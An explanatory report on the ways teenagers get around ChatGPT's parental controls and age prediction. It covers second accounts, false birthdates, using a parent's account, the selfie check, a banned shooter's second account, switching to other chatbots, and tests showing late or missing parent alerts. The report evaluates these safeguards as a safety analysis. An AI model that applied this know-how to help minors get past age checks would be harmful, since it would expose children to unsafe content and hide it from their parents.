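Yes, a teen can avoid the controls by opening a second ChatGPT account, without unlinking the first. A parent's settings and alerts apply only to the linked account, and OpenAI doesn't describe any notice to the parent when a teen opens another. The parent also can't see how much the teen uses the linked account, so they can't tell whether the teen has abandoned it.

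How much protection the teen loses depends mainly on the age OpenAI has for the other account.

### True age, false age or someone else's account

A 15-year-old who opens a second account with their real date of birth should go straight into ChatGPT for Teens, but the new account won't be linked to a parent. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, teens without a linked parent have to set any quiet hours themselves. A teenager who opened the account to escape them is unlikely to do that.

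A teen who gives an adult date of birth also loses the teen protections, unless age prediction later identifies the user as a minor. Even then, OpenAI can restore only those protections. It has no parent's account to link to the teen's, so no parent gets an alert.

Some teenagers will instead use a parent's or older sibling's account. Age prediction is harder there because most of the account's history comes from an adult. If the owner has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting age on that account, so a teenager who uses it gets the adult version however much they write about school. However, the teen's chats normally appear in the owner's history, where a parent has a fair chance of noticing them. OpenAI could also mistake an adult for a teenager, for example if a child asks homework questions on their mother's unverified account.

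A false age works at sign-up because OpenAI accepts the age a user enters. When ChatGPT for Teens came out in August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI estimates users' ages but doesn't verify them. ChatGPT never asked the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers to prove the ages they gave. OpenAI's policy requires under-18s to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI doesn't check for it at sign-up.

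If a teen gives a false age, the teen protections depend almost entirely on age prediction. Mark Beare, head of consumer business at the security company Malwarebytes, makes the same point in the company's *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), where he says he expects teenagers to "look for the seams".

### How age prediction works

OpenAI announced plans for age prediction in September 2025 and was rolling the system out by 20 January 2026. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares it to YouTube's system, which also infers age from how people use an account. OpenAI's model combines the user's stated age with signals from the account's history, usage patterns and conversation topics. The prediction can override a stated date of birth. It can also change, so an account that has had the adult version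 for months may still move to the teen version.

When that happens, the account stays open. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account settings show whether OpenAI treats them as under 18 or as an adult. They can ignore the prompt and keep using the account with teen protections. An adult who wants to leave the teen version has to pass Persona's selfie or ID check. The requirements vary by country, and Italy may require both.

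The ID check is stronger than the selfie check. Persona reads the date of birth on the ID and compares its photo with a selfie, so a teenager using a parent's driving licence should fail. A selfie alone gives only an estimate of age, so a 17-year-old who looks older might pass. That error would be hard to undo, because age prediction stops once an account is verified.

The bigger weakness is that people normally face this check only when they try to leave the teen version. Someone who claims to be 19 at sign-up gets the adult version without the check, and keeps it unless age prediction later moves the account to the teen version.

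*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an age prediction can take up to two weeks and users get some added content protections in the meantime. These protections are weaker than the ones in ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI's help page on age prediction doesn't list them. OpenAI's promise of a safer default in uncertain cases, taken literally, would go further and put nearly every new account in the teen version, since OpenAI knows little about someone who has just registered.

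Coverage has also varied by region. On 18 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's help page still listed age prediction as coming later to the European Union. A later version of the page doesn't mention a delay.

### The test with accounts registered as 19

The most detailed public test of age prediction comes from the same assessment that found missing alerts on newly linked accounts. In September 2026, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as young adolescents while using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours.

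They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, school clubs and middle-school homework. They mentioned wanting a driver's licence and needing their parents for transport and permission. They also said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

OpenAI didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version, limit their features, or ask the users to verify their ages.

ChatGPT's answers did reflect the age the testers gave. Fowler (2026) quotes one reply in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from inside the institute: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The language model used the age in its reply, but the separate system that classifies accounts didn't act on it. The institute worries that a parent who sees such a reply will assume the teen protections are on. That worry seems reasonable,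 because few parents would guess that a chatbot can tailor an answer to a 13-year-old while the company still counts the user as an adult.

OpenAI disputes that the institute's testing reflects how its safeguards work in practice. It told Fried that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and doesn't simply accept a stated age, and that a prediction may take two weeks.

That reply limits what the test can prove, because the testers stopped after seven days. They showed that a week of very strong hints wasn't enough, but OpenAI might have moved the accounts in the following week. Running the same test for a month would settle this with little extra effort.

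We also can't learn much about the interim protections from the test. The institute reported no visible change in content safeguards during the week, but there would have been no change to see if OpenAI applies the protections from the first day. To detect them, testers would have to send the same prompts from a verified adult's account and compare the answers.

The test also had smaller limits. The institute doesn't say how many accounts it used beyond "several", and all were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Together, the testers sent about 140 prompts a day, which may not resemble a real teenager's use, and OpenAI relies partly on patterns of use to predict age. But the testers revealed their supposed age far more plainly than a teenager who had lied at sign-up probably would. If age prediction has trouble identifying a user who keeps saying they are 13, it will presumably take longer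 to identify one who never mentions their age.

OpenAI has a fair reason not to react to a single remark, since the user may be a parent typing a question for a child, a novelist drafting dialogue, or a teacher trying out a worksheet. Repeated statements over several days, along with questions about lockers and middle-school homework, are much better evidence. Fowler argues that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version, and that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving access. At the least, OpenAI could apply the teen limits after several explicit statements and let any adult misidentified as a teen correct the mistake, which would fit its promise to choose the safer version when in doubt.

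The delay matters especially for second accounts because most of them are new. A teenager who opens one for a few upsetting conversations may stop using it before OpenAI makes any prediction.

The Family Online Safety Institute found weaknesses in ChatGPT's age checks in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That test is of little use here because OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction two months later.

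### How often is the prediction wrong?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate. The only public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plans to allow erotic chats for adults, which the company had just postponed indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. Sherwood News takes the same figure from the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

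ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, according to the Journal. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have been in the adult version.

It's unclear which minors the 12% covers. If it includes teenagers who gave their real age, many of whom would have been easy to classify, the error rate for those who claimed to be adults would be higher than 12%. The figure is also from early 2026. El Destape's *OpenAI endurece los límites de ChatGPT*, an Argentine news report from the autumn, says OpenAI has since strengthened age prediction, but gives no new error rate.

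The 12% figure and the institute's test, in which the system missed every account, could both be right. The 12% is an average across all minors, including many who have used the same account for months, while the test covered only one week of activity.

There is no public figure for how often OpenAI mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version as age prediction rolled out worldwide, and that they saw the identity check as an invasion of privacy.

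### Why catching more teens means misjudging more adults

An age-prediction system typically gives each account a score for how likely its user is to be under 18, and the company chooses the score at which an account moves into the teen version. Lowering that score catches more teenagers, but it also catches more adults who use the chatbot as a teenager might, such as by asking about algebra in the afternoon.

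Because most users are adults, even a small error rate among them affects a lot of people. Suppose one million accounts give an adult age, and 5% of them really belong to teenagers. That makes 50,000 teens and 950,000 adults. All the numbers in this example, including the rates in the table, are assumptions, and none are OpenAI's.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of teens caught | 60% | 88% |
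| Share of adults misjudged | 1% | 8% |
| Teens caught | 30,000 | 44,000 |
| Teens missed | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Adults misjudged | 9,500 | 76,000 |

The strict threshold catches 14,000 more teenagers than the lenient one but misclassifies 66,500 more adults, almost five extra adults for each extra teen. About three-quarters of the accounts moved into the teen version belong to teenagers under the lenient threshold, but only 37% do under the strict one, so most of the people OpenAI emails to ask for a selfie or an ID would be adults.

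ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If a billion accounts listed an adult age and the strict rates held, ChatGPT would mistakenly put 76 million adults in the teen version.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. An adult in the teen version can still use ChatGPT for most things and can leave by verifying. A 13-year-old in the adult version may never learn that the teen protections exist. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, which points towards the stricter threshold. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to go further and treat everyone as underage until they verify that they are adults. In the example, all 950,000 adults would then have to verify or accept the teen limits.

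Better evidence can reduce both errors. A longer account history is one source of it, so OpenAI has some reason to wait before it decides. An age signal from the phone's operating system would be another, and would not require two weeks of conversations. Light restrictions during the wait are also sensible, because they inconvenience adults little. But OpenAI would have to say what the restrictions are before parents could know whether they protect a teenager in the first two weeks.

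### Would OpenAI recognise the same person on another account?

Age prediction estimates a user's age but doesn't detect whether that person already has another account, which OpenAI would need to know to warn a linked parent. A mass shooting in Canada revealed that OpenAI had failed to connect two accounts to one person in a far more serious case.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025, after its software flagged the account and employees reviewed it. OpenAI concluded that she had misused ChatGPT to further violent activities, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company considered telling the police but decided that the activity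 did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious harm.

She also had another account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, explained the failure in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. OpenAI already had a system to detect people who return after it closes their accounts over violence, but the system missed her. OpenAI found the other account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

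AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes the second account as the shooter's way around her ban. The letter doesn't say when she opened it or what she used it for, so it doesn't show that better detection would have prevented the attack. But O'Leary wrote that under its newer rules, OpenAI would have reported the original account to the police.

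In seven lawsuits filed in California in April 2026, families of the victims question whether OpenAI really banned her. They allege that the company tells people whose accounts it shuts down how to resume using ChatGPT, including by opening a new account, as AFP's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026) reported. British Columbia has since sued too. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province says that OpenAI held her name, email and IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) for both accounts. If so, OpenAI may have had enough information to connect them. These are allegations, and OpenAI had not yet responded to the province's complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

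Tumbler Ridge is relevant here only because OpenAI failed to recognise her despite having a strong reason to do so and a system built for it. It was not a parental-control case. OpenAI closed her original account three months before it released parental controls, and none of these reports describes a parent's account linked to either of her accounts. Her age at the time of the attack would also have put her outside the teen version.

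In the February letter, OpenAI promised to strengthen that system, prioritize finding the highest-risk offenders, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. In the autumn it announced that ChatGPT may now end conversations that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if they recur, according to El Destape. The company also said it had made more than 200 reports to the authorities in the third quarter of 2026 over imminent threats of violence. Its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. That report would be a natural place to publish how many banned users OpenAI catches when they return.

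This might not help a parent whose teenager has opened a second account. The promise in the letter concerns people who return after serious violations, and a teen who registers again to avoid quiet hours hasn't committed one. The two problems overlap when OpenAI closes a linked teen's account over violent threats and the teen registers again. OpenAI tells the parent about the closure, but the new account isn't linked, so the parent gets no alerts from it.

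OpenAI could try to match teenagers' accounts by device, phone number or internet connection, but this would produce many false matches within families. Two sisters may share a laptop, and everyone in a house usually shares one internet connection. OpenAI could mistakenly tell a father that his son has a secret account when it belongs to the boy's older sister, which would also reveal to him that she uses ChatGPT.

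## Do teens move to other devices and other apps?

Many teenagers could move easily, because they already use AI on several devices and often use more than one chatbot. It is not known how many move because a parent has restricted one of them. The closest evidence comes from Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s and from Australia's age limit for social media, which most of the affected teenagers got around or never encountered.

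OpenAI cannot tell when a teenager opens Gemini instead of ChatGPT, though it might one day learn to recognise a teenager who opens a second ChatGPT account.

### Which controls follow a teenager?

ChatGPT's parental settings apply to the linked account across devices. A teen who signs in to that account on a school laptop should find the same quiet hours, and OpenAI can still alert the parent. On a friend's phone, though, ChatGPT is probably signed in to the friend's account. OpenAI would then treat the conversation as the friend's and send any alert to the friend's parent, if that family had linked accounts.

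ChatGPT's settings don't apply to other companies' chatbots, some of which are built into social media apps. Instagram and Snapchat both include one, and X includes Grok, which Common Sense Media (2026) rated unsafe for teens in January. A Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 1,458 American teens aged 13 to 17, published in December, found that about six in ten used Instagram and 55% used Snapchat. Those teens can use a chatbot without installing another app, and their parents may see the app they already have as a way to message friends.

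Unlike a chatbot's own parental controls, device and network controls can cover apps from any company, but they don't cover every device a teen might use. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link let a parent block apps and set time limits on a child's device. A network filter, often set on the home router, blocks chosen websites and services for every device on that connection. But Screen Time on a teen's iPhone has no effect on a school laptop, and a home filter has no effect on a phone using mobile data.

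The table applies when a parent has linked a ChatGPT account, set limits on the teen's own phone and put a filter on the home network.

| Where the teen chats | ChatGPT's parental controls | Limits on the teen's phone | Home network filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked ChatGPT account, own phone | Yes | Yes | On home Wi-Fi |
| Another chatbot app, own phone | No | If the parent includes that app | On home Wi-Fi, if it blocks that service |
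| Chatbot inside a social app, own phone | No | Usually only by limiting the whole app | Usually only by blocking the whole app |
| School laptop | If signed in to the linked account | No | On home Wi-Fi |
| Friend's phone | If signed in to the linked account | No | On home Wi-Fi |

A limit on an app can also fail to cover the same company's website. Qustodio, which makes parental control software, found that 46% of Australian children visited ChatGPT's website in 2025 but only 23% used the app, according to Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok*. Qustodio's *Annual Report 2025* ranks the site fifth among the sites children visited most that year, up from 18th in 2024.

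Device-level controls are limited, too. Screen Time can block Instagram at 9 p.m., but it can't turn off Meta AI and leave messages on. It also doesn't alert a parent when a conversation turns to suicide. To get that warning, a parent needs either the chatbot company's alerts or software that monitors what the child types.

The American company Aura sells software of the second kind, with an optional keyboard that records a child's typing. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) used data from this keyboard to study messages sent to chatbots in 2025. The study's list included 88 apps, far more than any chatbot company's controls cover. The child loses a good deal of privacy, and Aura still records nothing when the keyboard is off or the child uses a device without it.

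### How easily could they switch?

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot. When asked which AI tool they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's. The report's text gives these as shares of all children, but its chart gives them as shares of children who use AI. Either way, most children didn't name ChatGPT, so its parental controls wouldn't cover the tool they use most, even if every family linked accounts.

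Many children also use AI on more than one kind of device. Among children who used AI, 78% used it on their own phone, computer or tablet, 44% on a school device and 26% on a shared family device. Limits on a child's own device reach fewer of the younger users, since only 64% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on their own device. When asked what adults may not know, one child answered, "They don't know that I use it in school often." There doesn't appear to be a figure for use on friends' phones.

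The evidence on how many chatbots each teenager uses is mixed. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* lists the share of teens in Pew's December 2025 survey who had used each one:

- ChatGPT, 59%
- Gemini, 23%
- Meta AI, 20%
- Microsoft Copilot, 14%
- Character.AI, 9%
- Claude, 3%

These add up to 128% of teens. Divided among the 64% who used any chatbot, that makes an average of two each.

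The number of chatbot apps per user is lower in Aura's device data. Maheux and colleagues examined data from 3,363 American chatbot users aged 17 or under, covering January to September 2025. The median user typed into one chatbot app and the average was 1.29, though at least one child used 15.

The difference probably comes from the methods. Pew asked teens what they had used, on any device, while Aura recorded typing in apps on monitored phones and tablets. The Aura study also left out chatbots inside social apps, such as Meta AI. Most importantly for whether teens switch devices, it would miss a child who moved from a monitored phone to an unmonitored computer.

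Neither source shows anyone switching because of a restriction. A teen may use ChatGPT for essays and also use Gemini because it came with their phone. But someone who already uses two chatbots loses little when one becomes unavailable.

How well another chatbot can replace a restricted one depends on what teens want it for. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of American teens aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Chatbots are largely interchangeable for the first two uses. If ChatGPT's quiet hours start at 10 p.m., Gemini can answer the same algebra question, and the AI summary at the top of a Google search often can too. In the Common Sense Media survey, 75% of the children had used such summaries.

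Companionship is different, because a teenager may care which chatbot or character is answering. Estimates of companionship use vary widely. Aura (2025) announced that children use AI for companionship "42% of the time", based on more than 3,000 children and 42,000 days of activity. In a peer-reviewed study with almost the same sample size, and probably the same data, Maheux and colleagues classified only 6% of use as friend-like and 62% as using the chatbot as a tool.

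The peer-reviewed figures are shares of "user-app-days", each of which is everything one child typed into one app on one day. A single user-app-day could count towards several categories, including sexual role-play (15%), general role-play (9%) and romantic role-play (8%). Aura may have counted role-play as companionship, but it didn't define the term in its announcement. Aura (2026) reports that about 3% of chatbot conversations involved seeking emotional support.

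Most use is also very light. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed Aura data on 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17, from September 2024 to April 2025. About a third used AI apps, and the median user spent about 11 seconds a day on them (0.18 minutes). The heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day.

Heavier users are probably the most likely to look for a replacement. In the Common Sense Media survey, 20% of children who used AI said it would be hard to go without it for a month, compared with 42% of daily users.

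If teens move to another app, their parents may not recognise it. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in parenting and teenager forums on Reddit. Parents mentioned general assistants about as often as teenagers did (22% and 20% of posts), but companion platforms only about half as often. People who post on Reddit aren't typical families, but the pattern fits Pew's finding that many parents don't know their teen uses chatbots.

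### What happened after Character.AI's ban?

Character.AI's ban on character chats for under-18s is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on substitution, because its competitors carried on as before. Until the cut-off in late November 2025, under-18s could chat with characters for at most two hours a day. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, put the site's traffic at about 184 million visits a month worldwide at the time. The company gave teens lists of teen forums and mental health resources to use instead, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

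Nobody appears to have measured where former Character.AI users went after the ban. Aura's published data on conversations ends in September 2025, two months before the ban. Aura or Qustodio could check which apps those users opened in the months that followed, but only on devices the companies monitor.

The popularity of rival apps is poor evidence by itself that teens switched because of the ban. PolyBuzz was the most popular companion app among Australian children in Qustodio's 2025 data, but only about five weeks of that year came after the ban. PolyBuzz was also ahead of Character.AI in Aura's American data well before the ban, with 172 users to 128.

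Some teenagers probably never left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes the company's enforcement of age limits as weak and reports anecdotally that young people still got in. In Australia, Character.AI introduced age checks only in early 2026, according to eSafety. Anyone there who had claimed to be an adult could therefore have kept chatting for at least some weeks.

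Some teenagers reported wanting a replacement, and others reported giving up. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teens pleading for alternatives after the ban. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably by teenagers. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform after it restricted them and asked to verify their face.

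That second user left because of a privacy worry and may not have gone anywhere else. The study doesn't count how many people reacted each way, and it can't confirm anyone's age.

Small developers tried to attract the teens who left Character.AI. Dennis Colley, who launched a companion site from Canada in January 2026, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Another developer was promoting his site on Reddit and Discord, but it had fewer than 400 users. These examples show that teens had other sites available, but not how many switched to them.

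Moving to such a site could leave a teenager worse off. The Bureau found that many small platforms only require users to tick a box to confirm their age. Some offered characters built around self-harm or coercion, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". One site promised users their conversations were private and encrypted, but its developer could read all of them.

KQED reported that before the ban, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that cutting children off might put some at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public warning. No published count shows whether such harm followed. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, is also giving a judgement of risk rather than a measurement when she calls the competition for the company's former users "a race to the bottom".

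### What happens to the chats teens left behind?

Character.AI's bankruptcy has created a different problem for its former teenage users, because their chats are still on its servers. In November 2026, before the auction, 42 attorneys general asked the court to block the sale, or at least to exclude children's chats from any deal. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that these chats include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

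Under the Character.AI sale terms announced in early December, only adult users' accounts and chats go to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, so that those users can keep using the service, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. A Delaware court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. It is unclear whether Character.AI will delete the data it does not transfer.

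The exclusion may also miss teenagers who gave a false age. Over 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts list an age under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). If the company goes by stated age, a 15-year-old who got around the ban by signing up as 19 would count as an adult, and the buyer would get their chats. The states also say that the purchase contract doesn't require the buyer to honour requests to delete data.

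### How many teens get around other age limits?

The best measurements come from Australia, where certain social media platforms have been barred since 10 December 2025 from letting children under 16 create or keep an account. About three months later, the share of teenagers with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%, and the share using social media had fallen by five percentage points, according to an eSafety study reported in The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*.

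Account ownership therefore fell twice as much as use. Some teens may have kept using the platforms logged out or on someone else's account, but these figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, also found that most teens kept their access when it surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 in March 2026. More than 60% of those who had accounts before the law took effect could still get into at least one (Fortune, 2026). TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had each kept more than half of their users under 16.

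Much of this continued use required no evasion. In eSafety's study, around half of the teens still using the apps said the platforms had never checked their age. In the Molly Rose Foundation's survey, about two-thirds said the platforms had taken "no action" to remove or deactivate existing accounts. Other teens claimed to be 16 or older, or got past faulty checks. These findings are all self-reported, and some teens may have hidden their use from the researchers because it broke the rules.

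The British evidence is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate children from adults. When the UK's age checks for pornography took effect in July 2025, providers of VPNs, which hide a user's location, reported a surge in sign-ups, but many of the new customers may have been adults who didn't want to show an ID. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion chatbot sites that found between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK. That figure also doesn't show whether any visitors came because another service had turned them away.

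The Australian results apply only partly to chatbots. They suggest that an age limit achieves little if the company doesn't check ages, which also applies to a chatbot that accepts whatever birthday a user types. But they are mostly about teenagers who stayed on the same platforms, whereas a teen whose parent restricts ChatGPT can switch to a competing chatbot.

Social networks are also harder to replace than chatbots. A teenager who quits Instagram loses touch with the friends who stay, so they have a strong reason to get around the rule instead. A chatbot works just as well when none of their friends use it. Australia's law also covered the largest platforms at once, while ChatGPT's quiet hours leave every other chatbot available. Restricting one chatbot therefore probably leads to more switching, and fewer attempts to get around the restriction, than Australia's social media law did.

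Attachment to a particular character makes switching harder. After a companion app changed, one user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues wanted the familiar character back, including its wording, emojis and excited punctuation. A new app wouldn't have that character or their past conversations. A teenager attached to one chatbot therefore has more reason than most to look for a replacement, but is less likely to find one that feels the same.

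## If the accounts stay linked, do the alerts and limits work?

The alerts and limits do not work reliably. Between October 2025 and September 2026, several groups of testers described a crisis to ChatGPT from a linked teen account, and the alert to the parent came late or not at all. OpenAI disputes the largest of these tests, and part of its objection is sound. Some of the other limits, such as the ban on sexual role-play, worked well.

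### How OpenAI produces a safety notification

Software checks a linked teen's conversations for signs of danger. When it flags one, a small team of specially trained people reviews it. At the launch in September 2025, Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* reported that these reviewers were full-time employees and that OpenAI would send them the conversation. If the reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent.

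The alert doesn't include what the teen wrote. Platformer reported that parents could, at launch, ask OpenAI for more details, including when the conversations took place and whether the teen had explored a particular method of self-harm. On its help page from October 2026, OpenAI explains how parents can ask about an alert but doesn't promise those details.

OpenAI added alerts about violent threats in July 2026 and announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August. The Youth AI Safety Institute says the eating disorder alerts didn't start until 10 September and that OpenAI never told parents when they went live. These alerts cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex. Reviewers check them before they go out, as they do with self-harm alerts, but OpenAI says its process for account closures may differ.

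An alert can fail because the software doesn't flag the conversation, a reviewer decides it isn't serious enough, the review takes too long, or the email lands in a spam folder. Testers outside OpenAI can't tell which of these happened, because in each case they see only that no alert has reached the inbox.

Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time and staff. OpenAI's Lauren Jonas told CNN that the company has enough reviewers to meet its one-hour target. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of Fairplay found that hard to imagine and asked how many chats OpenAI flags each day and how long reviewers spend on each. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media was more concerned about whether the software flags the right chats, and noted that teens in the Netherlands or Singapore talk about distress differently from American teens.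 OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either figure Golin asked for.

### Early tests of the alerts

The Washington Post tested the controls the week they came out. According to LiFO's Greek summary, *ChatGPT*, the Post's tester received an alert about a dangerous conversation 24 hours late, and the setting that blocks image generation didn't always work.

Common Sense Media (2025) also reported in October that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. Torney told Engadget that when the organisation tested the alerts again in November, they took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and some never came despite very explicit messages.

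In a test from the same month, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found weak age checks and reported that its simulated teen account also ran into delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases inside the chat. Its testers concluded that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", in a passage quoted by Malwarebytes. TechRepublic notes that the test predates ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI became a FOSI member in 2026.

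In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin tested which subjects set off an alert. They sent messages written in a child's voice from one linked account and watched the parent's inbox. Messages about fraud, hate speech, malware and invading someone's privacy produced no alerts. Messages about physical harm, pornography and health produced some, and those about physical harm were the most likely to. In two examples, the alerts arrived after four and 12 minutes.

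OpenAI had promised alerts about self-harm but had never said it would report fraud or malware, so the missing alerts are less surprising than the ones that arrived. One of the two quick alerts followed a question about making a large firecracker, and OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention alerts about explosives or pornography either. Parents may therefore receive some alerts they wouldn't expect from OpenAI's description.

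Two companies that sell monitoring software to parents got opposite results. *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* (Nelson, 2026) reported in January that repeated, explicit messages produced no alert. AirDroid reported that messages about self-harm produced alerts within two minutes in June 2026. Both companies compete with OpenAI's free controls, so I would normally discount a bad result from either, but AirDroid's was favourable. However, two minutes is a very short time for a person to review a conversation.

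### The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests

The institute's October 2026 assessment contains the most detailed tests of the alerts. For one of them, the testers set out to find how much it takes to trigger an alert. They created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage birth dates and no chat history, linked each to a parent's account before the first message, and left the settings on their defaults. Then they played four characters:

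- a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who is suicidal after a betrayal by her boyfriend
- a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm
- a 17-year-old who is restricting her food after earlier treatment for an eating disorder
- a 16-year-old who has been purging for a year

Each conversation ran for a fixed time: under five minutes, 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or, for two of the characters, an hour. The testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges. No account produced an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

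Testers also ran the institute's standard set of mental health prompts, over a much longer period, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for crisis help, such as a hotline number or a referral to a doctor.

| | New accounts | Long run before ChatGPT for Teens | Long run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked teen accounts | More than a dozen | One | One |
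| Prompts | Not published | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts needing crisis help | Not published | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | None arrived | Three hours and three days | Within an hour |

The long runs produced four alerts for 792 prompts that needed crisis help. These figures don't give a detection rate, because a message can warrant a hotline number without warranting an alert to a parent, and OpenAI may treat several days of similar messages as one concern. The two later alerts arrived within OpenAI's target time, but the two earlier ones missed it, one by almost three days.

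Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI didn't send another when the testers kept writing about the same subjects. A parent who had talked to their child after the first email could reasonably have taken the silence as a sign of improvement.

The institute says some mental health apps made for teenagers do much better. When it tested them, a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The institute accepts that a service as large as ChatGPT may need a different system.

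### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI says the testers didn't give the alerts time to start working. When it reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. OpenAI later added this information to its help page.

The company has made this objection with varying confidence. It told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing "may have" finished before the controls were fully active (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) includes a longer version of the statement, which adds that "if that was the case", the tests wouldn't establish whether alerts work. But a spokesperson told NPR outright that the testers hadn't waited long enough, according to KJZZ's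 *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*.

Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also suggested a technical issue may have delayed the alerts. Such an issue would be a fault in the product rather than the test. The article also says the OpenAI Foundation provides part of the institute's funding, so the institute has no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

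After hearing the objection, the institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that "several" had passed the activation period and still produced nothing. The institute hasn't published how many accounts that was, or how long each had been linked when its conversation began.

The number of working accounts affects how much a lack of alerts proves. For example, if OpenAI's system caught half of all such conversations, two working accounts would both produce no alert one time in four, which would prove little. With five accounts, that would happen only about one time in 32, so a lack of alerts would be strong evidence that the system catches fewer than half.

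The lack of alerts for accounts linked too recently is not evidence about whether detection works. Parents should know, though, that if they link the accounts after a frightening evening, they may get no alerts that night.

The test has other weaknesses that OpenAI doesn't mention in its public replies. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and parents couldn't get alerts about those before 10 September. The institute began its post-launch testing on 25 August and doesn't give dates for all of these conversations, so some may have taken place before such alerts were possible. The suicidal 14-year-old said her father was abusive and would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. A careful reviewer might have hesitated to alert him, and OpenAI doesn't explain what its reviewers do when the parent may be the danger.

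None of this explains the alert that came three days late. By then, the 13-year-old's account in that run had been linked for far longer than three hours, and the alerts already covered the subject.

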